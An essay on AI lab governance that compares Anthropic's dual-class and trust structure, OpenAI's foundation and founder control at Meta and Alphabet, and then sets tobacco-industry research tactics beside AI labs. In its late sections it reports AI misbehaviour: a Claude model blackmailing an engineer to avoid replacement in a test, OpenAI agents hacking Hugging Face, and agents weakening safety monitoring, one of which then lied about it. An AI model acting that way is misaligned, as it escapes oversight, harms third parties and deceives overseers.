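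Google adopted the same ten-to-one ratio when it listed in 2004. Ten years later it issued another class of shares with no votes, so that it could pay staff and buy companies with stock without weakening its founders' control. Larry Page and Sergey Brin gave up their executive jobs in 2019 but still have a little over half of the votes at Alphabet, so they could replace Sundar Pichai, who runs the company.

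Critics object that nobody can replace the founders. In 2019, about 68% of the votes from Meta's outside shareholders supported replacing Zuckerberg with an independent chairman, but the proposal failed. Activist shareholders also raised children's safety at annual meetings for years. Meta resisted them, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters report.

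The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued more broadly in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that the best person to run a company when it lists may be the wrong one twenty years later, yet the founder's extra votes usually don't expire. They added that founders tend to sell shares over time while keeping control, so they bear less and less of the cost of their mistakes.

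Founder control hasn't obviously hurt investors. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites these figures and adds that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had several classes. But good returns don't answer the complaint about children's safety. Most investors buy Meta's stock for its profits, and they might well use deciding votes to demand more advertising. Shareholders are therefore a much less reliable check on a founder who makes money in a harmful way than on one who wastes it.

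### Anthropic's classes of shares

Zuckerberg alone holds the powers that Anthropic divides among several groups. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, it sold Class A shares to the public but also had two special shares that investors can't buy. The Founder LLC, which belongs to the seven co-founders, holds the only Class F share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the only Class T share.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Claim on profits |
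|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of general shareholder votes | Yes |
| F | The Founder LLC | 50.1% of general shareholder votes | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Amazon and Google hold the fifth class, the non-voting Class N.

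Anthropic's founders had no extra votes until this listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. They needed extra votes to control the company because none of them owns much of it. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* that Dario Amodei's stake was about 2%. The seven founders together own roughly a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If they do, they will hold just over half of the votes with about 2% of the shares.

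Lichtenberg notes that an Anthropic co-founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep the same say over Class F. Zuckerberg could not give away that much of his Meta stock and stay in charge, because his votes depend on how much he keeps. After promising to give away 99% of his Facebook shares, he asked in 2016 for a new class of non-voting stock that would have let him do so without losing control. Investors sued, and Facebook dropped the plan the next year.

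The founders' control is narrower than Zuckerberg's in other ways. They must agree among themselves, and they choose only three directors. A founder leaves the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. Class F disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any takeover of the board.

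### A shareholder vote and a board vote

If an investor proposed that Anthropic publish the agreement governing its trust, and this counted as an ordinary shareholder resolution, the outcome would depend on whether at least four of the seven founders agreed on how to cast their Class F votes. If they didn't, the Class F votes would generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

| Class A votes in favour | What the founders do | Total in favour | Result |
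|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Four or more oppose it | 44.9% | Fails |
| 90% | No majority either way | 90% | Passes |
| 10% | Four or more support it | 55.1% | Passes |

In the first row, 90% of the Class A votes is 0.90 × 49.9%, or 44.9% of the total. Even with every Class A vote, the proposal would lose by 0.2 points. Anthropic therefore warns buyers in its prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote.

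Four founders can therefore outvote every other shareholder, but they don't necessarily control the board. If the trust's four directors voted to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, they would win four to three even if every other director voted no. The founders' 50.1% wouldn't matter, because shareholders don't vote on that question and the founders can't remove the trust's directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding shareholder power and board power together as if they were percentages of one vote.

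The trust's majority has been less solid in practice. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the trust hadn't replaced him by early October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, explains that this left three directors from the trust and three others, and that the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie. He would therefore normally have decided any disagreement between the two groups.

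### How independent the trust is

The trustees are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. They choose their own successors. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Their expertise is in running institutions, so it might be hard for them to challenge Anthropic's engineers about whether a model is dangerous.

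The trustees choose directors, give advice and receive advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but the trust does not manage the company or set its strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that trustees can also block some major decisions, though Anthropic had not disclosed the terms. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, calling the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier found nothing explicit in the prospectus that requires executives to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model.

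The trust shows signs of being close to the people it oversees. The founders helped select the first trustees. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with the company, but trustees who might later want a job there have a reason to avoid conflict with it. Anthropic has also put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles board nominations, using a Nasdaq exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over the board.

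Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. If so, the employees would decide a serious dispute between the founders and the trust, much as OpenAI's employees did in 2023 when they threatened to leave with Sam Altman. Employees are a check on founders, but Anthropic's employees own stock and mostly chose to work for these founders, so they may not side with the trustees.

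### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI has changed its legal form twice. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders and must use its assets for its charitable purpose. In 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control to raise money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and most of its members left within days. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety, according to Stokel-Walker. The directors already had all the legal power they needed, so a better-drafted charter would not have kept them on the board.

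In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the business. Former employees and other critics objected, and OpenAI dropped that proposal after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the final plan, completed in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of it.

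The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI, which is more than Anthropic's trust can do at Anthropic. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted both conditions in a memorandum with California's attorney general. Attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf and can go to court if a charity misuses its assets, so a government official with no money in OpenAI has some influence over the company. No official has an equivalent agreement with Meta, because Meta was never a charity.

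This arrangement also has weak points. Under OpenAI's procedures, Altman or a person he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee must intervene to reverse the decision. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. However, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", although she thinks the settlement is stronger than the earlier proposals.

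The OpenAI foundation's 26% stake would be worth about $325 billion at the company's latest valuation, while Anthropic's trust has no such stake. If the foundation halted an important release, it would also reduce the money it has for charity, so its directors could sincerely persuade themselves that allowing the release would do more good.

The agreement may also change. One expert told Fortune that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to go public at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

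### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024. He argued that Altman and Greg Brockman had taken his money for a charity and turned it into a business for private gain. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring but let the case go to trial. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding.

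The case was decided on timing, so the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI's founders broke a promise. But it shows how hard it is for a donor to hold a charity to its original purpose. Musk had unusual wealth, a personal grievance and emails from the founding years, and he still lost. The attorneys general are probably the only outsiders who can enforce OpenAI's mission in practice.

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC reported in 2025 that the company had dropped that status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

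### Comparing the five companies

| Company | Who controls the shareholder votes | Who chooses the directors | Duty to a public purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, a little over half | The same two, if they agree | None |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% in 2025 | Zuckerberg | None |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, about 82% at listing | Musk | None |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders jointly, 50.1% | The trust chooses four, the founders normally choose three | Yes |
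| OpenAI | Not yet listed | The foundation chooses all of them | Yes |

The old criticism of founder control applies most directly to SpaceX and Meta, where one person can win any vote alone. It applies less strongly to Alphabet, because its founders need each other's votes and leave daily decisions to Pichai. Google DeepMind has no separate protection. Its leaders negotiated for years for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

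Being a public benefit corporation constrains a company less than it seems to. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance profit against the company's public purpose, so a ChatGPT user or a town next to a data centre cannot. Courts also give directors wide discretion if they are informed and have no conflict of interest. The law protects directors who sacrifice profit for the mission but rarely requires them to do so.

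### AI Now's study of the structures

On the day Anthropic listed, the AI Now Institute published *Public Good or Private Gain?*, in which Maroussia Lévesque (2026), a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, examines whether these legal structures affect what the companies do. Lévesque compares the structures and practices of three companies that profess almost the same aim of benefiting humanity. Google is a traditional corporation, OpenAI has moved from a nonprofit to a capped-profit company to a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with a trust. Lévesque then considers ways to enforce the companies' missions.

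Lévesque concludes that the companies converge despite their different legal forms. All of them "ultimately move to the beat of the market", settling any conflict in favour of financial interest. This suggests that legal form does not matter a great deal, since otherwise Google should behave differently from Anthropic, and OpenAI should have changed its conduct as it changed its form. The companies converge because AI is expensive, and a company that must keep raising money to train and run its models has to satisfy its funders. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

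This is close to Schneier and Sanders' view that market pressure overcomes good intentions, but it is easier to test because it rests on a comparison of three companies. That comparison is limited because companies that compete for the same customers, chips and researchers will resemble each other in many ways whatever their charters require. OpenAI's history seems to offer a better test, since it is one organisation under three legal forms. But OpenAI changed its form because it wanted more investment, and its need for money may have caused both the new structure and the new conduct.

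Lévesque's conclusion is also sweeping. It covers any tension between the mission and money, so a single case in which a lab knowingly gave up significant money for its stated principles would count against it.

### Commitments that the labs weakened

The most important reversal at Anthropic came in February 2026. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had committed to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with them, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this promise and said it would publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safety measures. It kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it led the field and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant.

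Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told *Time* that it would help nobody if the company stopped while its competitors raced ahead. He could be right, because if the most careful developer pauses and the others don't, less careful companies will build the most advanced models. But every lab can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will stop first. Anthropic also knew it had competitors when it adopted the policy in 2023, and the policy was valuable because it didn't depend on what they did.

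The pressure to drop the commitment came from competition, not shareholders. Anthropic was still private, and its largest outside investors had no votes. Class F stock would not have preserved the commitment, because the founders agreed with dropping it and no voting structure can remove competition.

Other labs have also weakened their promises. Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and removed the pledge in February 2025. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on how to control very powerful AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received close to that much. Google is an ordinary corporation and OpenAI was still under its nonprofit's control, so these cases support Lévesque.

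### Costs that the labs accepted

In the month it dropped the pause commitment, Anthropic also refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which can discourage military contractors from buying from it. Anthropic kept both limits and went to court.

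The contract was worth less than 1% of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of the year, but the designation threatened much more, and an angry government can hurt a company in many other ways. Some customers and employees admired the refusal, which may have made up for some of the losses, but Anthropic couldn't have counted on that. The refusal is a clear exception to the claim that these companies always choose money.

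Two other examples are weaker. Anthropic gave up sales when it restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. A broad release could also have exposed the company to lawsuits and regulation, so caution was partly in its own interest. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it doesn't make image or video generators because it prefers to spend its computing power on research and safety. That may be sincere, but a company that is short of chips and earns most of its money from businesses might make the same choice for commercial reasons.

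A company also doesn't need a special structure to give up revenue. In 2018 Google decided not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, after thousands of its employees protested. Google had no trust or public-benefit duty, but its staff were hard to replace.

These cases suggest a narrower conclusion than Lévesque's. The labs sometimes give up a contract, a product or a few months of sales, but none has given up its place in the race to build more powerful models, and they have tended to rewrite commitments that might have required them to. Mowshowitz finds the same division in Anthropic's prospectus. The company will accept outside evaluators on its own, but it thinks the whole industry must act together on other measures to slow down.

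### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a US research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision on pausing. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers had counted over 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

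The facts behind the accusation are largely undisputed. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that self-improving AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Kaplan's defence of the February decision also answers the statement, which came nine months later. He and the signers disagree about what would happen if Anthropic held back. Its participation might reduce the danger if others would build the same systems just as soon and less carefully, but it adds to the danger if Anthropic's speed makes its rivals hurry.

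The signatures can't settle that question, and people who want faster AI presumably signed for different reasons from people who fear it. But the statement weakens part of Anthropic's inherited reputation. The company has long benefited from the belief that people who worry about AI safety see it as their company, and many of them evidently don't.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite receiving a warning that the founders and the trust might make decisions that hurt the share price. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, more than any company before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares opened 34% above the offer price (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Either buyers thought the likely profits were large enough to make up for such decisions, or they didn't expect Anthropic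 to make many of them.

### Protecting a mission or protecting the founders

Anthropic argues that without Class F, public shareholders could punish the company for putting safety first. In its prospectus, it describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The argument has some merit, since an ordinary board that had refused the Pentagon might have faced a campaign by investors to replace it. Anthropic's founders can now refuse a profitable contract, delay a model or give money away without fear that a hedge fund will force them out.

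The objection is that founders' extra votes also protect them if they are wrong or stop caring about the mission. Zuckerberg's control let him ignore both investors who wanted quick profits and investors who worried about children. Anthropic's founders will have less to gain from profit than Zuckerberg does once they give away most of their shares, which makes it easier to believe that they would sacrifice some of it. But Bebchuk and Kastiel would point out that owning less of the company also means they would bear very little of the cost of a bad decision.

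So the defence depends on somebody other than shareholders being able to stop the founders. Nobody inside Meta or SpaceX can. Anthropic has designed a trust for this purpose, and because the trust can replace most of the board, it is a far stronger check than anything Zuckerberg faces. But it is untested, and outsiders have had trouble judging it because Anthropic kept the trust's governing agreement private. loops argues that a company whose legal purpose is to benefit humanity should publish the agreement.

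Founder control also offers less protection than its defenders suggest. It prevents investors from dismissing the founders, but not from selling their shares or declining to buy more. Anthropic has to pay for the computing power it has ordered, and its employees expect their stock to hold its value. If the founders slowed the company down, they would keep their votes but might still lose customers and staff to OpenAI. Class F lets seven people make that choice, but their decision in February 2026 suggests they would slow down only if their competitors had to as well.

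## How tobacco firms shaped research, and whether AI labs do the same

Trustees, regulators and shareholders can restrain a company only if they know what its products do, and much of that knowledge comes from the company itself. Cigarette makers took advantage of this for more than forty years by funding friendly research, casting doubt on the rest, and asking for more evidence before anyone acted. Critics call these methods the tobacco playbook. People who compare technology companies to tobacco companies often mean these methods rather than the number of people cigarettes killed.

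### The Plaza Hotel meeting and the Frank Statement

By late 1953 at least five published studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and *Reader's Digest* had publicized the link in an article called "Cancer by the Carton". Cigarette sales and tobacco share prices fell. Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, invited the heads of the other large cigarette companies to the Plaza Hotel in New York on 14 December. All but one of the major companies took part. The historian Allan Brandt described what followed in his expert testimony, the US Department of Justice's *United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D*.

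The executives hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. PBS's *A Council of War*, which dates the meeting a day later, quotes a memo asking for a campaign that was "entirely 'pro cigarette'". They wanted a committee to inform the public. John Hill, who ran the firm, thought that simply calling the harm unproven would look self-interested, and advised them to pay for research instead. Brandt, in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, explains that Hill valued science because it had a reputation for being disinterested, which advertising could never have. Hill, who had given up smoking for his health in the early 1940s, rejected personal attacks on researchers and told his staff to find scientists who already doubted the link with cancer.

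In January 1954 the tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers. They claimed there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that experts disagreed about the cause. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which would pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health".

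The committee had its offices one floor below Hill & Knowlton's, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. Its first chairman was the retired head of a cigarette company. Its executive director came from Hill & Knowlton and had no scientific training, and industry lawyers oversaw its work. In 1959 its scientific director listed its research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors. Over about forty years the industry spent more than $300 million on this research and publicised the sum as a sign of its concern.

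Sugar companies used the method before tobacco companies did. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes a similar body that the sugar industry founded in 1943. The tobacco committee hired that body's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954, so he may well have brought the method with him.

### What the companies knew

Ten months before the Plaza meeting, Claude Teague, a scientist at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published evidence and wrote that clinical studies tended to confirm the relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1956 his colleague Alan Rodgman isolated several cancer-causing compounds from Camel cigarette smoke and concluded that the company needed to remove all or almost all of them. By 1959 Rodgman's laboratory had identified about thirty compounds of the same family, eight of which caused skin cancer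 in mice.

Meanwhile the industry's committee kept telling the public that nobody had proved a link. The day after the Plaza meeting, Timothy Hartnett, the committee's first chairman, had written that one of the roughest hurdles would be "how to handle significantly negative research results". Many companies pay for research that favors them, but the cigarette makers also publicly denied their own scientists' findings of harm.

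Outsiders learned this mainly from leaked documents and lawsuits. The first research based on the industry's internal papers appeared in 1995, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. In 1998 the companies agreed to close the committee, by then called the Council for Tobacco Research, as part of a settlement with American states. The federal government sued them the next year, and in 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that most of the large companies had committed fraud and racketeering. She found that they had suppressed research and, for more than fifty years, had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public," as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*.

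An earlier appeals court ruling prevented Kessler from imposing large payments. She ordered the companies to keep their internal documents public for another 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2006), and to publish corrections. The first corrections came almost 64 years after the Frank Statement. The companies had appealed, and the corrections began running in newspapers and on television in November 2017, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*.

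### How honest research can mislead

The committee's money supported a good deal of sound science, and the scientists who took it did not have to lie. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls the main mechanism of influence "industrial selection". A company finds scientists whose methods or opinions already suit it and funds them without interfering in their work.

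To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a product is harmful and 20 laboratories each study it twice a year. Ten laboratories follow users for years, and 80% of their studies find the harm. The other ten run experiments lasting a few weeks, and only 20% of their studies find it. The manufacturer then pays each of the second ten to run eight studies a year.

| | Long studies (finding harm) | Short studies (finding harm) | Share of all studies that find harm |
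|---|---|---|---|
| Before the company's money | 20 (16) | 20 (4) | 50% |
| After the company's money | 20 (16) | 80 (16) | 32% |

Someone who counts studies will now think the evidence leans the other way, even though the product is as harmful as before and every scientist has reported the results accurately. Peer reviewers can't detect this, because they judge one study at a time. The effect also grows, because better-funded laboratories train more students and their leaders become journal editors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research on drugs for irregular heartbeat, where manufacturers supported the scientists whose methods tended to make the drugs look safe and effective. A large trial later found that some of these drugs raised the death rate.

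A company can also pay for true findings about other causes of the harms linked to its product. The tobacco industry supported research into whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer, and Coca-Cola has paid for studies of how inactivity causes obesity. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see the same pattern in a study by Facebook's researchers, who argued that users were more responsible for political polarisation than the site's algorithm.

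Technology companies have an advantage that cigarette makers lacked, because they run the product while others study it. In 2020 Meta worked with outside academics to study the effects of Facebook and Instagram during the US election. It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which made such content less common during the study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting factories with air filters only while someone measures the pollution. Meta had a reason to limit harmful posts before an election, so the measures don't prove that it wanted to influence the study's results. But the reviewers and editors of at least one of the papers did not know about the measures.

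### The Grey Hoodie Project

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, made the fullest comparison between the two industries' funding of universities. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which the cigarette company Philip Morris secretly looked for European scientists who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. They identified four goals that funding served for tobacco companies, and gave examples of how it could serve big tech in the same way:

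- **Looking socially responsible.** Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM helped found the Partnership on AI in 2016 to study AI's effects on society. The human rights group Access Now resigned from it, having seen no sign that it changed the companies' attitudes.
- **Influencing universities' events and decisions.** At NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, all but one of the workshops on ethics from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with present or recent ties to big tech.
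- **Influencing the questions that scientists ask.** Google told its own researchers to "strike a positive tone" in papers on some subjects.
- **Finding sympathetic academics.** Eric Schmidt, then at Google, cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it.

They also counted how many computer science professors had received money from big tech, by searching the websites and CVs of tenured and tenure-track research professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. "Direct funding" meant a grant or an award to the professor. "Any tie" also included a company's support for the professor's doctoral or postdoctoral work, and any job, consultancy or internship. The percentages leave out professors who published too little information to classify.

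| Professors | Number | Direct funding | Any tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| With a paper on AI ethics since 2015 | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The figures for each university add up to these totals, except those for AI professors with any tie. The Stanford and Berkeley figures in that category are identical to those for ethics, probably because of a copying error.

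The 97% figure leaves out 16 unclassified ethics professors. If none of them had a tie, the share would be 65%, still a majority. But the list of 14 "big tech" companies is broad, so a single internship at Intel, Samsung or Uber would count as a tie. The list also names OpenAI, one of today's leading AI labs. The figures for direct funding are more informative, and there the share was 58% for both ethics professors and other AI professors. This suggests that the companies were funding AI research in general, with no sign that they were singling out the people most likely to criticise them.

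The study also didn't test whether professors with funding reached more favorable conclusions than those without it. The evidence for such an effect comes from other fields. For example, scientists funded by the tobacco industry were less likely to find that second-hand smoke caused lung cancer.

Abdalla and Abdalla admit several limits. The four elite universities they studied may not resemble the rest. They also acknowledge that most people think big tech has done more good than harm, and that harm from an algorithm is harder to trace than a death from smoking. They do not claim that the companies intend to distort research, since nobody has forced big tech to open its files as the courts forced tobacco firms to. They say they chose tobacco partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction", because colleagues had become defensive when they raised conflicts of interest without the comparison.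 That may get a reader's attention, but it also brings disgust at a lethal product into the question of who pays for a professor's computers. Mohamed Abdalla disclosed a past internship at Google, which would count as a tie under the study's wider measure.

### Asking for more evidence

The second part of the playbook is to argue that it is too early to act. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) presents three unattributed statements that are hard to tell apart, and invites readers to guess whether each concerns tobacco, climate change or AI. One comes from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence" about smoking. Another comes from members of Congress who opposed a California bill on advanced AI in 2024.

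The three researchers accept that policy needs evidence, but they object to a standard of proof so high that governments cannot meet it until the harm has happened. They add that the companies facing regulation control much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in early 2023, for instance, the company corrected it but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

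Casper and colleagues also found undisclosed interests in an article by 17 researchers, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which asked for strong evidence before governments adopt rules that are hard to reverse. Five of the 17 had ties to companies that regulation might affect. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies such as Databricks and Together.ai. The article later carried a note that some authors had other affiliations, without naming them. None of the ties Casper and colleagues list involves OpenAI or Anthropic.

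Similar wording is weak evidence of similar motives, because careful people with no financial stake also ask for evidence. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who does so as one group. What is already known matters more than the wording. In 1954 the evidence about smoking was already in medical journals and in Reynolds's own files, so the call for more research was dishonest. For AI, the evidence varies by risk. Researchers have measured flattery by chatbots in controlled experiments, but nobody has observed an AI system killing large numbers of people, and a legislator can honestly doubt that one will.

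Casper and colleagues offer a way around this disagreement, which is to have the first rules produce evidence, for example by making companies document and report risks. A company can hardly object that such rules are premature because too little is known. The proposal also makes it easier to judge a company that asks for more evidence. A lab that does so while letting outsiders examine its systems is acting quite differently from the tobacco committee, which asked for more evidence while running a programme designed not to find it.

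### Where the newer labs differ from tobacco

AI labs have more control over the evidence than cigarette makers had. To find out whether smokers died younger, the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill asked some 40,000 doctors about their smoking habits and recorded which of them died over the following years. They didn't need a cigarette company's permission. Anyone can pay to use Claude or ChatGPT, but only the company that makes a model can let a researcher watch it in training, test it before release or read the logs of its use inside the company.

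These restrictions affect which dangers outsiders can find. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers could not have caught this, because they usually saw only the finished model shortly before its release, and the problem arose much earlier. Apollo is a testing organisation that wants earlier access, so it stands to gain from the argument, but the timing supports it.

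The labs also employ many of the people who study AI risk, which could produce industrial selection through hiring. Someone who believes that a company can build very powerful AI safely is more likely to take a job at Anthropic than someone who believes that nobody can. If enough researchers sort themselves this way, the well-paid research will be about how to make the next model safer, and less of it will be about whether to build that model. This could happen without anyone suppressing research. The worry is reasonable but not established, because some people at the labs do think the work is dangerous and say so.

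The tobacco committee's lawyers refused proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. The labs' grants look different. In December 2023 OpenAI, with support from Schmidt, offered $10 million for research on how to control AI systems smarter than people, on the premise that such systems are dangerous. Some critics would call this industrial distraction, since a focus on future catastrophes may draw attention away from present harms. Whether such warnings help the companies is a separate question.

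The clearest difference is that AI labs publish damaging findings about their own products, whereas Reynolds never included Rodgman's findings in its advertisements. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced in a fictional test scenario. Apollo and OpenAI have jointly reported that, during one stage of training, models can increasingly favour what they predict will earn a high score over what the user asked for. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *Fortune*.

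These disclosures aren't equally good evidence of candour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the company's model Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This is alarming, but it also shows customers that the product is very capable. The Hugging Face attack had a victim outside the company, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping it secret. California has also required large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state since January 2026.

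An admission is more convincing when it embarrasses the company and could have been kept private. ABC News reported that on 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, and OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Disclosing this seems unlikely to help OpenAI sell subscriptions.

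The other labs have at times been less forthcoming. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety information about the model some weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a safety report and published one in August. These delays weaken any general claim that AI labs, unlike tobacco companies, are open about their products, though they don't show that either company was hiding a harm.

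### Looking for findings that a lab has hidden

The comparison with tobacco would be exact if a lab's own researchers had found that a product caused serious harm and the lab had concealed or denied it. Publishing many other unwelcome findings would not be a defence, since a company can disclose most incidents and still conceal one.

Meta has the best-documented cases. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal papers showing that the company's researchers had found harmful effects of Instagram on teenagers' mental health. In 2025 four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their claim that the company had deleted or edited evidence of risks to children using its virtual reality headsets. They also said its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect such data. Meta replied that any deletions were meant to protect children's privacy. If the employees are right,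 Meta's lawyers acted much like the tobacco firms' lawyers. These cases concern Meta's social networks and headsets, not its AI models, but the same chief executive runs all of them.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also cite Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its research on AI ethics. In 2020 Google asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take its employees' names off it. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. The paper, published in 2021, mostly brought together risks that other researchers had already described, so it was not a secret finding like Rodgman's. But Google's request shows that it was willing to interfere with research about a product that later became central to its business.

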